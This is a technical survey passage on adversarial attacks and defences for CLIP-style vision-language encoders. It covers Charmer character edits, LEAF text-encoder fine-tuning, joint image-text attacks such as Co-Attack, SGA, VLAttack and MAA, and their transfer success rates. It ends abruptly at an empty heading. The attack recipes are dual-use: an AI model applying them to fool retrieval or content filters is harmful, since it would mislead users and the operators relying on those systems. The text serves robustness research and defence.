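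The researchers did not apply the rule against new English words in this test. That probably matters little, because a news item in this dataset has about 40 words and changing one seldom changes the topic. A more serious concern is that a single picture represents a topic such as business only crudely. Many items may have been nearly tied between two topics before the attack, and a small shift would then be enough to change the answer. Classifiers trained specifically for AG-News are harder to fool. Charmer needed 3.7 edits on average to mislead a BERT model that Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues tested.

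On COCO, one edit makes the three models lose between 18% and 24% of their correct first results, even under the rule against new words. These losses may understate what an attacker could do, because Charmer targeted an unrelated sentence instead of directly trying to lower the right photograph's rank.

Edits also affect image generators that use these text encoders. With two edits per caption, the generator SDXL produced completely different images for two of the first five COCO captions. Five captions are far too few to estimate a rate.

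These text attacks do less damage than pixel noise. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, an image attack at only 1/255 left a CLIP model with at most 9.3% accuracy on any of the four datasets. PGD can adjust every pixel value at once, whereas Charmer with a one-character budget has only a few thousand possible strings to search.

Search results can change a lot even without an attacker. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) made everyday changes to 190 video search queries and compared the rankings of about a million video frames before and after. The changes included typos, punctuation, synonyms, paraphrases and cutting a query down to its keywords. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means nothing in common, they estimated a baseline difference of 0.57 across seven encoders.

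Synonyms and paraphrases changed the results more than typos did. Part of the effect of a word-level attack on retrieval therefore comes from a general sensitivity to rewording, and a fair test would compare the attack with replacing words with random synonyms.

Tran and Rossetto found that even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the ranking of frames. Punctuation hardly moved the text embedding, but it changed the ranking far more than such a small movement would suggest. This is less surprising in a collection of a million frames, where many have almost the same similarity to the query.

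One of the seven models replaces CLIP's text encoder with Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters. The resulting model was among the most stable overall and handled paraphrases best, but it did poorly when Tran and Rossetto reduced queries to keywords, which many people use to search.

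## Making the text encoder robust

A developer can make CLIP more robust to altered text by fine-tuning its text encoder on such text, much as FARE fine-tunes the image encoder on altered images. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues do this with LEAF (Levenshtein efficient adversarial fine-tuning). The loss is nearly the same as FARE's, but the attack had to be new because adversarial training attacks every caption in every epoch, and searching through strings is slow.

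### The loss and the training attack

LEAF keeps a frozen copy of the original text encoder, $\psi_{\text{Org}}$. It trains the new encoder $\psi$ to give an edited caption $S'$ the embedding that the old encoder gave the clean caption $S$:

$$L_{\text{LEAF}}=\max_{S'\,:\,d_{\text{lev}}(S,S')\le k,\ S'\in\mathcal{C}(S)}\big\|\psi_{\text{Org}}(S)-\psi(S')\big\|_2^2.$$

The released encoders use $k=1$, so they were trained on captions with one edited character. The set $\mathcal{C}(S)$ contains the sentences that satisfy the rule against new English words.

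This loss uses no images or labels, so a developer can train the text encoder alone and combine it with any image encoder made for the same CLIP model, including a FARE encoder. The developer can also use the trained text encoder directly in an image generator built on CLIP's text embeddings. The researchers trained on 80,000 captions from a web dataset for 30 epochs, using a single GPU.

LEAF's training attack searches for the worst edit in two steps, the first of which chooses where to edit. The caption "a dog runs along the beach" has 53 positions where an edit can go. LEAF draws 50 of them at random and, for each, makes a copy of the caption with a space in that position, so each copy has at most one edit. It then embeds all the copies and keeps the position whose copy has the embedding farthest from the original caption's, for example the "o" in "dog".

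The attack then tries 50 random characters in place of the "o" and again keeps the version that is farthest away. If "dig" comes up, the rule rejects it because it is an English word, and the attack uses the unedited caption instead. The rule allows "dqg". If the attack keeps "a dqg runs along the beach", the training step updates the weights to move its embedding towards the original embedding of "a dog runs along the beach".

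This search can easily miss the worst edit. The 50 draws are independent, so some repeat, and on average they cover only about 33 of this caption's 53 positions. In a 250-character news item, they cover about a tenth of the positions.

### Why constant work per caption matters

Charmer, the stronger attack that the researchers use for testing, tries every position in the text and then every character at the best 20 positions, so its first step requires more evaluations for longer texts. LEAF's attack always evaluates 100 versions, 50 in each step.

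The fixed number matters because a GPU is fastest when it processes many inputs together. With 128 captions in a batch, LEAF embeds 6,400 sentences together, chooses a position for each caption, and then embeds another 6,400. Charmer needs a different number of versions for each caption, which makes it hard to attack a whole batch at once.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues compared the attacks by training a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, for one epoch with each. They then measured accuracy on news items from AG-News, using Charmer as the test attack.

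| Training attack | Seconds per batch | AG-News accuracy, clean (%) | 1 edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, best 20 positions | 118.19 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Charmer, best position only | 15.17 | 76.4 | 60.2 |
| LEAF, 50 draws | 3.23 | 76.6 | 59.8 |
| LEAF, 20 draws | 1.83 | 76.9 | 58.3 |

LEAF with 50 draws is 37 times faster than the full version of Charmer and loses 0.4 points of robust accuracy. At these speeds, the attacks in a training run of 18,750 batches would take about 17 hours with LEAF and 26 days with Charmer, and longer for larger encoders. The researchers describe LEAF as an order of magnitude faster than even the faster variant of Charmer, but the table shows a factor of 4.7, or 8.3 if LEAF uses 20 draws. That variant would have taken a little over three days, which is still feasible.

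LEAF's times also varied much less from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 0.17 seconds, compared with 53.68 for Charmer and 28.98 for the Charmer variant that uses less compute.

With a single draw in each step, the attack is a random typo and involves no search. Training the larger ViT-L/14 text encoder on these random typos raised its robust accuracy on AG-News from 44.5% to 54.4%, which is more than half of the improvement from training with 50 draws, which reached 63.2%.

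### Four pairings of encoders

The researchers tested all four combinations of standard and robust image and text encoders for ViT-L/14. The robust image encoder is FARE, trained at 2/255. The image attack, also at 2/255, does not change the class prompts, and the text attack changes one character of a news item. All figures are percentages.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
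|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| FARE | Standard | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Standard | LEAF | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Making only the image encoder or only the text encoder robust gives no protection against attacks on the other input. Using robust versions of both protects against attacks on either input, and robust accuracy on ImageNet is only 1.6 points lower than with FARE alone.

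AG-News is a text classification task, but the image encoder affects its scores because a picture represents each of the four topics. Replacing the image encoder with FARE changes the embeddings of all four pictures, even without an attack on them. Similarly, LEAF changes clean ImageNet accuracy because the class prompts pass through the text encoder.

With ViT-L/14, switching to FARE's image encoder raises clean accuracy from 74.4% to 78.7%. This is probably because the four pictures happen to suit it, since the same switch slightly lowers clean accuracy with the two larger models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. Comparing relative losses removes most of this effect. One edit makes 40% of the correct answers wrong with two standard encoders and 43% with FARE alone, but only 19% with LEAF, regardless of the image encoder used with it.

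The paper's appendix also has a test without pictures, in which short phrases such as "Business News" represent the topics. Clean accuracy is much lower, at 54.8% for the standard text encoder and 53.5% for LEAF. Under attack, LEAF scores 34.7% and the standard encoder 17.9%. This gap of about 17 points is similar to the gap in the test with pictures.

LEAF reduces the damage from edits but leaves much of it. For ViT-L/14 on AG-News, the strongest one-character edits that Charmer found moved the standard encoder's embedding by an average squared distance of 82.6, and LEAF's by 41.7. The remaining movement is enough to cause many errors when the classes are close together. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews labelled positive or negative, the model with both robust encoders classifies 71.9% correctly. One edit lowers this to 23.2%, compared with 6.8% for the model with standard encoders.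 Both are well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The protection extends beyond the single edit used in training. On AG-News, LEAF is more accurate than the standard text encoder for every attack size from one to five edits, and the standard encoder's accuracy is close to zero from four edits on. Training on two edits instead of one raised robust accuracy on the one-edit test only from 63.2% to 63.5% and lowered clean ImageNet accuracy by about two points.

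### Retrieval and image generation

In the COCO retrieval test, editing two characters lowered Recall@1 from 49.11% to 30.66% with standard ViT-L/14 encoders and from 48.71% to 40.22% with FARE and LEAF. The attack thus reduced the number of correct first results by 38% for the standard model and 17% for the robust one. Both the training and this test exclude edits that create new words, so the result doesn't cover a change from "bear" to "beer".

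The larger models gain about as much under attack but lose more on clean queries. With ViT-g/14, Recall@1 after two edits rises from 37.51% to 48.71%, while clean Recall@1 falls from 60.64% to 55.98%. These comparisons replace both encoders, so some of the drop on clean queries may come from FARE.

Tran and Rossetto independently tested LEAF's ViT-H/14 model on everyday changes to video search queries instead of an attack. It was among the three most stable of the seven models they tested. When the changes were typos, punctuation or case, this model and the one with a Llama 3 text encoder returned results that overlapped most with those for the original query. This is useful evidence because LEAF trains on edits that few people would make by accident. Its attack often inserts symbols and digits, which Tran and Rossetto consider untypical of real queries.

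For image generation, the researchers put LEAF encoders into SDXL, which has two text encoders, without retraining the rest of the generator. They used CLIPScore, in which another CLIP model rates how well the generated image fits the original caption. On clean COCO captions, the score barely changed, from 31.90 to 31.80. After two edits, it was 24.65 with the standard encoders and 27.14 with LEAF. After four edits, it was 19.07 with the standard encoders and 22.45 with LEAF.

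LEAF therefore prevents about a third of the damage from two edits and about a quarter of the damage from four. In the paper's five examples with two edits, every image made with LEAF resembles the one for the clean caption, although one has the wrong number of objects.

Editing a caption can also make an image generator produce unwanted content. With the standard encoder, Stable Diffusion 1.5's filter for explicit images flagged 0.64% of images generated from clean COCO captions and 2.16% of those generated from captions with two edits. With LEAF, it flagged 0.46% and 0.62%.

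As a side effect, training made captions easier to reconstruct from their embeddings. The researchers tried to reconstruct 100 captions by searching for texts with similar embeddings. They recovered 34.4% of the words with the standard ViT-L/14 text encoder and 46.4% with LEAF, though mostly in the wrong order. They present this as a gain in interpretability, but a stored embedding may also reveal more of a private text.

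### Training without the rule against new words

Dropping the rule during training makes the text encoder more robust but can greatly reduce image classification accuracy. The table shows results for ViT-L/14 with FARE as the image encoder. Before LEAF training, clean ImageNet accuracy was 74.7% and AG-News accuracy after one edit was 44.5%.

| Draws per step | With rule: ImageNet, clean | AG-News, 1 edit | Without rule: ImageNet, clean | AG-News, 1 edit |
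|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 | 54.4 | 74.7 | 57.6 |
| 5 | 74.8 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
| 20 | 73.6 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| 50 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 66.3 |

With 50 draws, leaving out the rule raises the AG-News score by 3.1 points but lowers the ImageNet score by 7.1. Training on two edits without the rule is worse still, and clean ImageNet accuracy falls to 53.3%.

This is probably because the encoder learns to ignore differences between real words. Suppose the training captions include "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a hog". Without the rule, the attack can turn the first into the second. The loss then pulls the embedding of "a photo of a hog" towards the original embedding of the dog caption, while training on the hog caption pulls it back. The embedding ends up somewhere between the two original embeddings, which makes the class names harder to tell apart.

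The researchers embedded the prompts for ten ImageNet classes and found, consistent with this explanation, that the prompts moved closer together as the number of draws and edits increased. A random typo seldom produces another word, so training with one draw does no harm. A thorough search is more likely to find such words because they change the embedding a lot.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that training needs the rule. Their figures support this for thorough searches, but a weaker search without the rule does about as well. Five draws without the rule give 72.0% on ImageNet and 62.9% on AG-News, using a tenth of the evaluations, compared with 72.6% and 63.2% from 50 draws with it. The comparison slightly favours training without the rule, since the AG-News attack may also create new words. A test that forbids new words might show a clearer difference between the two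 options.

### Word substitution

LEAF does not test attacks that replace whole words, because such attacks often change the caption's meaning. That is a good reason not to train on them but a weaker reason not to test them, since people could check whether a sample of the altered captions kept their meaning.

The closest direct evidence comes from text classification, and it suggests that robustness to typos does not carry over to word-level attacks. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues trained BERT on character edits from five random starting points and measured accuracy every 100 steps. Accuracy under character edits rose steadily, but accuracy under the word-level attack TextFooler did not improve. The training also lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.2%.

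The same is plausibly true of LEAF, because the encoder can learn to read a typo such as "dqg" as "dog", but a substituted word has no misspelling to correct. The rule against new words also keeps most substitutions out of LEAF's training. This is right for "cat" in place of "dog", but it also means that the encoder isn't trained on harmless replacements such as "puppy".

Tran and Rossetto found that synonyms and paraphrases still changed the search results of LEAF's model considerably, even though it handled typos well. No attacker chose these edits, so a word-level attack would probably do more damage.

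*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* gives an idea of how much damage text attacks do when the text encoder has no robustness training. It tests eight defences, including TeCoA and FARE, that fine-tune only CLIP's image encoder. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, BERT-Attack lowered their text-to-image retrieval scores, averaged over Recall@1 and Recall@10, by between 46% and 52%. FARE's score fell from 76.0 to 41.3. Some of these losses are correct responses, because the attack changed what some captions meant. Running the same attack on LEAF would show whether its training helps against replaced words.

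### Joint attacks

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues also did not test the two robust encoders together against attacks that alter both the image and the text of the same input. They trained the encoders separately and say that jointly optimised perturbations might still succeed.

Defending the image and text encoders separately may not protect a model when both inputs are altered, because retrieval and classification depend on the similarity between the two embeddings. Suppose the right caption's similarity score is 0.04 higher than that of the best wrong one. If an altered image and an edited caption can each reduce this lead by at most 0.03, the model withstands either attack alone. But an attacker who uses both could reduce the lead by up to 0.06, and the wrong caption would then rank first. The robust accuracies of 46.0% and 63.2% are therefore weak evidence of how the model would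 perform under a joint attack. They also come from different datasets.

How well FARE and LEAF together withstand a joint attack remains unclear. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance*, from October 2026, comes close to testing this with two attacks that alter images and captions together, but all eight of its defences keep CLIP's original text encoder, and LEAF is not among them. MMCoA, by Zhou and colleagues, instead trains both encoders together on altered images and texts.

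## Attacks on image and text together in matching and retrieval

A seller who uploads a product photo and description can alter both, and the two changes together may cause an error that neither would cause alone.

### The joint threat model

A joint threat model gives the attacker an image budget and a text budget at once. For an image $x$ and a text $S$, the attacker may choose any pair in

$$\mathcal{J}(x,S)=\{(x',S') : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ S'\in\mathcal{T}(S)\},$$

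where $\mathcal{T}(S)$ is the set of permitted texts, such as all captions with one replaced word. Using the whole image budget leaves the text budget untouched. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, define the threat in this way. They allow one replaced word and require a cosine similarity above 0.95 between the sentence embeddings of the old and new text. An L2 budget on the image would fit the definition equally well, but the main attacks in this section all use L-infinity.

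The set $\mathcal{J}$ includes the pairs in which only the image or only the text has changed. An attacker with both budgets can therefore do everything that an attacker with one of them can. Let $R_{\text{image}}$, $R_{\text{text}}$ and $R_{\text{joint}}$ be the robust accuracies under the strongest possible attack of each kind, and let $R_{\text{each}}$ be the share of inputs that withstand every image-only attack and also every text-only attack. Then

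$$R_{\text{joint}}\le R_{\text{each}}\le\min(R_{\text{image}},R_{\text{text}}).$$

If image attacks succeed on 40 of 100 inputs and text attacks succeed on 30 others, robust accuracy is 60% against image attacks and 70% against text attacks, but only 30 inputs withstand both attacks applied separately. Joint robust accuracy is therefore at most 30%, and it could be zero because those 30 inputs may still fail when the image and text change together.

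The inequality holds for the strongest attacks, but real attacks can miss the best perturbation, so a poorly designed joint attack may do worse than simply replacing a word. Even so, if a joint attack succeeds on more inputs than the image-only and text-only attacks added together, the model must have failed on some inputs only because both parts changed. If it succeeds on fewer, the totals alone do not show whether there were any such inputs.

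### A worked example on a circle

Suppose all embeddings lie on a circle and the model matches an image with the nearest text. The image is at 0 degrees, the correct text at −30 and a wrong text at 50. The attacker can move the image and the correct text by up to 8 degrees each.

| Attack | Image | Correct text | Distance to correct text | Distance to wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −30 | 30 | 50 |
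| Image alone | 8 | −30 | 38 | 42 |
| Text alone | 0 | −38 | 38 | 50 |
| Both | 8 | −38 | 46 | 42 |
| Both, in the same direction | −8 | −38 | 30 | 58 |

The image starts 20 degrees closer to the correct text than to the wrong one. Moving the image towards the wrong text reduces this lead by 16 degrees, because the image gets 8 degrees closer to the wrong text and 8 degrees farther from the correct one. Moving the correct text away from the image reduces the lead by 8 degrees. Neither change alone causes an error, but together they reduce the lead by 24 degrees, so the model matches the image to the wrong text.

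A second budget is enough to cause this error without coordination, because the attacker makes the same two moves that would be best against the image alone and the text alone. Coordination matters when an attack doesn't specify the direction of each move. An attack that only moves each embedding as far as possible from its starting point might move both in the same direction, as in the last row. The correct text is then as close to the image as it was before the attack, and the wrong text is farther away.

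A joint attack can beat an image-only attack because it has a second budget, for changing the text, and because the two perturbations can be chosen to work together. Comparing it with an attack that perturbs image and text independently under the same two budgets removes the first advantage.

### Separate attacks and Co-Attack

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, first combined two existing attacks without coordinating them. They ran PGD on the image for ten steps at 2/255 and used BERT-Attack to replace one token of the text. The goal of each attack was to move its own input's embedding as far as possible from the original.

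The experiments covered CLIP, ALBEF and TCL. All three models have an image encoder and a text encoder, and ALBEF and TCL add a multimodal encoder that combines the two outputs. For retrieval, ALBEF and TCL first shortlist candidates by the similarity of the separate image and text embeddings, then rank the shortlist with the multimodal encoder.

Attacking both inputs was more effective on average than attacking one, but the two changes sometimes cancelled each other out. In one example, ALBEF had to judge whether a sentence followed from a picture. Altering the picture alone changed the answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but altering both left the answer correct. Zhang, Yi and Sang also measured the angle between the shifts that the two attacks caused in ALBEF's multimodal embedding. The angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees, so the attacks sometimes shifted the embedding in opposite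 directions.

Their Co-Attack alters the text first and then adapts the image to it. It uses this order because a search over words is hard to steer towards a complicated objective, while PGD can follow a gradient. Against CLIP, the text step is the same as in the separate attack and gives an altered caption $S'$. The image step then solves

$$\max_{x'}\ D(\phi(x'),\phi(x))+\alpha\,D(\phi(x'),\psi(S')),$$

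where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used here to measure how far apart two embeddings are. The first term pushes the image away from its original embedding, and the second pushes it away from the altered caption. The authors set $\alpha$ to 3 and found that any value from 1 to 5 worked about as well. For ALBEF and TCL, the attack instead pushes the multimodal embedding of the altered pair away from that of the original pair.

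Most tests of such attacks use Flickr30K, whose test set has 1,000 photographs with about five captions each. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are for image-to-text retrieval on this dataset. The model ranks captions for a photograph, and the attack succeeds if the top-ranked caption is no longer correct.

With equal budgets, Co-Attack had a higher success rate than the separate attack on both CLIP (73.8% vs. 64.0%) and ALBEF (70.6% vs. 65.7%). On COCO, Co-Attack did better on CLIP (51.0% vs. 46.3%) but worse on ALBEF (58.8% vs. 60.5%). The ALBEF result on COCO is an exception to the paper's claim that Co-Attack outperforms all the other attacks.

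*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later ran both attacks, altering one input at a time. Its rates are higher than the original rates, probably because it counts only inputs that the model got right before the attack. All figures in the table are percentages, and the attacker has full access to the model.

| Model | Attack | Image altered | Text altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
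| ALBEF | Separate | 52.5 | 11.6 | 65.7 |
| ALBEF | Co-Attack | 75.5 | 9.2 | 77.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Separate | 70.9 | 28.3 | 79.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Co-Attack | 87.7 | 28.3 | 93.3 |

On both models, Co-Attack with only the image altered beats the separate attack with both altered, so most of its advantage must come from a better image attack rather than from matching the image to the altered text. Its image attack is probably better because it pushes the image away from a caption, and retrieval depends on how well the two match. The separate attack only pushes the image away from its own starting point. An attacker who leaves the caption unchanged can use the same objective as Co-Attack.

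Coordination may still have some benefit. On CLIP, altering the text as well as the image reduces the share of surviving inputs by 30% in the separate attack and by 45% in Co-Attack. But on ALBEF, it reduces the share by 28% in the separate attack and by 7% in Co-Attack.

### SGA and transfer between models

Lu and colleagues found that Co-Attack loses most of its strength when transferred to other models. They traced about half of the failures to photographs having several correct captions. Of the images that Co-Attack altered using ALBEF, 80.6% no longer matched any of their captions in ALBEF. But in other models, 41% to 51% of these successful images matched a caption that the attack had not used.

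Set-level guidance attack (SGA) therefore pushes the image away from all its captions. It also uses copies of the image at five scales, from half to one and a half times the original size, so that the perturbation depends less on how one model processes fine detail. With $S_1,\dots,S_M$ for the captions and $g(x',s)$ for the altered image resized by a factor $s$, the attack has three steps:

$$S_i'=\arg\min_{S_i'}\ \cos(\psi(S_i'),\phi(x)),$$

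$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{s}\cos(\phi(g(x',s)),\psi(S_i')),$$

$$S'=\arg\min_{S'}\ \cos(\psi(S'),\phi(x')).$$

It first replaces one word in each caption to make the caption less similar to the original photograph. It then alters the photograph so that, at all five sizes, it is dissimilar to all the altered captions. Finally, it returns to the original caption and picks the word replacement that makes the caption least similar to the altered photograph. The budgets are the same as Co-Attack's, 2/255 for the image and one word for the text, but the attacker needs to know the photograph's other captions.

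The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of adversarial image-text pairs that Lu and colleagues made using ALBEF and tested on TCL, which has the same architecture but different training, and on CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Target | Attack | Image altered | Text altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | Separate | 3.1 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| TCL | Co-Attack | 4.6 | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| TCL | SGA | 21.2 | 12.6 | 45.4 |
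| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Separate | 9.0 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Co-Attack | 7.2 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | SGA | 10.9 | 27.2 | 33.4 |

SGA's result on TCL is the best evidence here of a joint effect. Its image-only and text-only rates sum to 33.8%, but altering both reaches 45.4%. At least 11.6% of the inputs therefore withstood each single attack but failed under the joint one. As the circle example shows, this could happen without coordination, because the two shifts add up. Checking for coordination would require combining SGA's image-only perturbation with an independently chosen word and comparing the result with 45.4%.

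On CLIP, the joint success rates are only slightly above the text-only rates and below the sums of the image-only and text-only rates. The separate attack succeeds on 29.3% of inputs when it replaces one word, and adding image noise raises this by less than two points. Co-Attack does worse when it changes both image and text than the separate attack does with text alone. Its word changes plausibly transferred less well because it chose them to disturb ALBEF's multimodal encoder, which CLIP lacks.

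Lu and colleagues also observe that attacks transfer better from ALBEF and TCL to CLIP than in the opposite direction. With SGA, the success rate is 33.4% from ALBEF to CLIP and 13.4% from CLIP to ALBEF. The gap is nearly the same for text-only attacks, at 29.3% and 9.6%. The direction of transfer may therefore matter less than how easily a replaced word misleads the target model, and CLIP is more sensitive to such replacements.

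The image encoder makes some difference to how well attacks transfer between two CLIP models. SGA image-text pairs prepared on the ViT-B/16 version fooled the ResNet-101 version on 38.8% of inputs, while pairs prepared on ResNet-101 fooled ViT-B/16 on 31.2%.

### VLAttack

VLAttack, by Yin and colleagues, targets models fine-tuned from a public model for a task such as answering questions. The attacker has the public model's weights and can query the fine-tuned model to check whether an attempt worked.

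VLAttack starts with the image and uses half of its 40 PGD steps on it. Its loss is the similarity between the features of the clean and the altered image in every block of the network, not just in the final embedding. If the altered image does not change the target's answer, VLAttack restores the original image and tries one-word replacements from BERT-Attack. It stops as soon as the answer changes, so many of its successes alter only the image or only the text.

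If every replacement fails, the attack searches over both inputs. It ranks the candidate texts by their similarity to the original and tries them in order. For each one, it queries the target with the current image and the new text, updates the image using that text as guidance, and queries again. Changes to the image carry over from one text to the next. The usual image budget is 16/255, eight times that of Co-Attack and SGA.

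Yin and colleagues tested VLAttack on question answering and similar tasks instead of retrieval. In 5 of 13 tests, its success rate exceeded the sum of the image-only and text-only rates. The gap was largest for the OFA model on VQAv2 questions, where the image-only attack succeeded on 54.1% of inputs, the text-only BERT-Attack on 10.2% and VLAttack on 78.8%. At least 14.5% of the inputs therefore fooled the model only when the attacker could alter both image and text.

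Their ablation separates the sources of this gain better than most published comparisons. The first version tries the altered image and the altered text only separately, so it succeeds whenever either works alone. The second also queries the target with the altered image paired with each altered text, but doesn't update the image further. The full attack adds the guided updates. On every task in this comparison where the researchers altered both inputs, the second version beat the first, and the full attack beat both.

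The improvement from the first version to the second shows that using both budgets on the same input helps. The further improvement from the full attack suggests that adapting the image to the text helps too. Part of that last gain may instead come from the full attack querying the target twice for each text, which gives it more chances to succeed. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes VLAttack as querying the target model exhaustively.

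The automatic success rates also overstate how often the answers became wrong. Crowd workers saw the original image and question and judged 650 answers that a model called ViLT gave after the attack. They called 287 (44%) definitely wrong and 307 definitely correct, while the automatic success rate for this model was 78.1%. The automatic test accepts only the most common human answer, so it probably counts some reasonable alternatives as errors.

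### How much of the transfer comes from the text

*MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of image-only and joint attacks. The perturbations were prepared on CLIP ViT-B/16, with an image budget of 4/255 and a text budget of one word, then tested on other models. In each pair of figures below, the first is the success rate when only the image is altered, and the second is the rate when both image and text are altered. The text-only column comes from a separate table in the same paper.

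| Target | Text only | Co-Attack | SGA | VLAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24.8 | 7.5 / 27.8 | 15.6 / 32.1 | 8.3 / 30.5 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 8.9 / 35.9 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 13.4 / 41.3 |
| ALBEF | 9.2 | 2.8 / 11.4 | 5.1 / 14.9 | 2.9 / 11.3 |
| TCL | 9.6 | 5.2 / 12.6 | 7.1 / 16.3 | 6.1 / 14.5 |

The table's text-only column is needed to avoid overstating the joint effect. Altering the text as well as the image raises Co-Attack's rate on ViT-L/14 from 7.5% to 27.8%, but BERT-Attack reaches 24.8% by altering the text alone, so the image perturbation adds only 3.0 points. The joint rate is below the sum of the two single rates in every cell except SGA on ALBEF, where it exceeds the sum by about half a point.

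Image perturbations account for most of the attack's success when the attacker has the target's weights. With full access to ViT-B/16, the three image-only attacks already succeed on 90.6% to 99.9% of inputs, which leaves little room for text changes to raise the rate. Text changes contribute more than image perturbations when the attack has to transfer to another model.

Zhang, Bai and Huang suggest that text attacks transfer well because most of these models share the same text encoder. That may explain transfer between ALBEF and TCL, but CLIP has a different text encoder, and words chosen on ALBEF work better on CLIP than on ALBEF itself. In Lu and colleagues' tests, these text-only attacks succeeded 29.3% of the time on CLIP and 11.6% on ALBEF.

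Another explanation is that many of BERT-Attack's replacements change the caption's meaning, for example by replacing "dog" with "cat". Every competent model should respond to such a change, so it would transfer almost perfectly without exploiting any weakness. The success rates include these cases along with real errors.

MAA improves the image attack and, like the others, uses BERT-Attack for the text. It enlarges the altered image by a factor of 1.25 to 2 and moves a cropping window across it, so that the perturbation has to work on many partial views. It also pushes the altered image's features away from those of the original in every layer. Its success rates were 54.4% on ViT-L/14, 73.1% on ResNet-101, 31.8% on ALBEF and 41.1% on TCL.

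The enlarged crops account for most of the improvement. Without them, MAA's rate on ViT-L/14 falls to 25.5%, less than a point above BERT-Attack alone. Since the word replacement is the same in both versions, the 29-point difference must come from an image perturbation that transfers better. Testing the full MAA image attack with unchanged captions would show how much of its success still depends on the replaced word.

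### Later transfer attacks

Later work mostly keeps the same structure and tries to make the perturbations more varied. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) reports that image augmentations borrowed from single-input attacks make a joint attack less effective against the model used to prepare it. It also criticises earlier attacks for choosing the text using only the altered image, and uses the original image as well.

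*A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) widens the set of candidate words, then resizes the image and shuffles and rotates blocks of it. It reports black-box improvements of up to 11.17% over earlier attacks. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) also alters the text first, then refines the image with a contrastive loss. In November 2026, *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* listed SGA among image-based attacks, which fits the evidence that progress since Co-Attack has come mainly from changes to how the image is attacked.

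Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, also assume full access to the model. They use its attention to find the image regions and words that matter most to its answer, then alter both. In their tests on question answering and spatial reasoning, models that combine image and text in more complex ways seemed to rely more on the text than on the image. Model size had no clear relation to robustness.

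Retrieval tests also give the attacker more control than a seller would have. *HQA-VLAttack* defines the joint attack as altering every image and every text in the collection. A seller can alter only one image-text pair, which must compete with other people's unaltered captions. The published rates could be too high or too low for that case, because altering the competing captions can make them match the seller's photograph more or less closely.

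### Do published comparisons control for the second budget?

The comparisons of Co-Attack and SGA with separate attacks allow both sides to alter the image by up to 2/255 and replace one word, so an extra text budget cannot explain the difference in success rate. But the attacks also differ in their image objectives, their optimisers and the number of image copies they use. Any of these can increase the success rate without any interaction between image and text.

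In Zhang, Yi and Sang's tests, an image-only attack that computed its gradients over five scaled copies of the picture nearly matched Co-Attack on ALBEF but not on CLIP. On ALBEF, it succeeded on 70.2% of inputs, compared with 70.6% for Co-Attack, which also replaced a word. Co-Attack reached 72.2% when it used the scaled copies too. On CLIP, the image-only attack succeeded on 58.9% of inputs, compared with 73.8% for Co-Attack.

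The optimiser also affects transfer. Lu and colleagues added momentum to Co-Attack, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step. The success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL rose from 15.2% to 25.4%, but the rate on ALBEF itself fell from 77.2% to 64.9%. Momentum slightly reduced the transfer of the separate attack, so its effect depends on the objective.

SGA's ablations are consistent with this. Using five image sizes instead of only the original raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL from 34.0% to 45.9%. Using one caption instead of five lowered it to 40.0%, so the captions, which are the part that uses the other modality, contributed about half as much as the resizing. Starting with the image instead of the text made almost no difference (45.8% compared with 45.4%). An extra round of image and text changes raised the rate to 48.4% but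 doubled the computation.

Comparisons of attacks on ordinary image classifiers have had similar problems. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings and found that some failed to beat established baselines. They concluded that earlier studies may not have compared the methods fairly.

A cleaner experiment would fix the image objective, the augmentations and the number of steps, and run the attack in four ways: on the image alone, on the text alone, on both independently, and on both with each perturbation adapted to the other. Recording the outcome for every input would show which pairs fail only when both the image and the text change. The difference between the last two conditions would measure how much coordination helps. VLAttack's ablation comes closest to this design, but it covers question answering and related tasks, not retrieval.

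## Training one model against image, text and joint attacks

MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training), by Zhou and colleagues, fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders together on altered images and altered texts. Their 2024 paper was the first broad study of such training, with tests on 15 image classification datasets.

### The two losses of MMCoA

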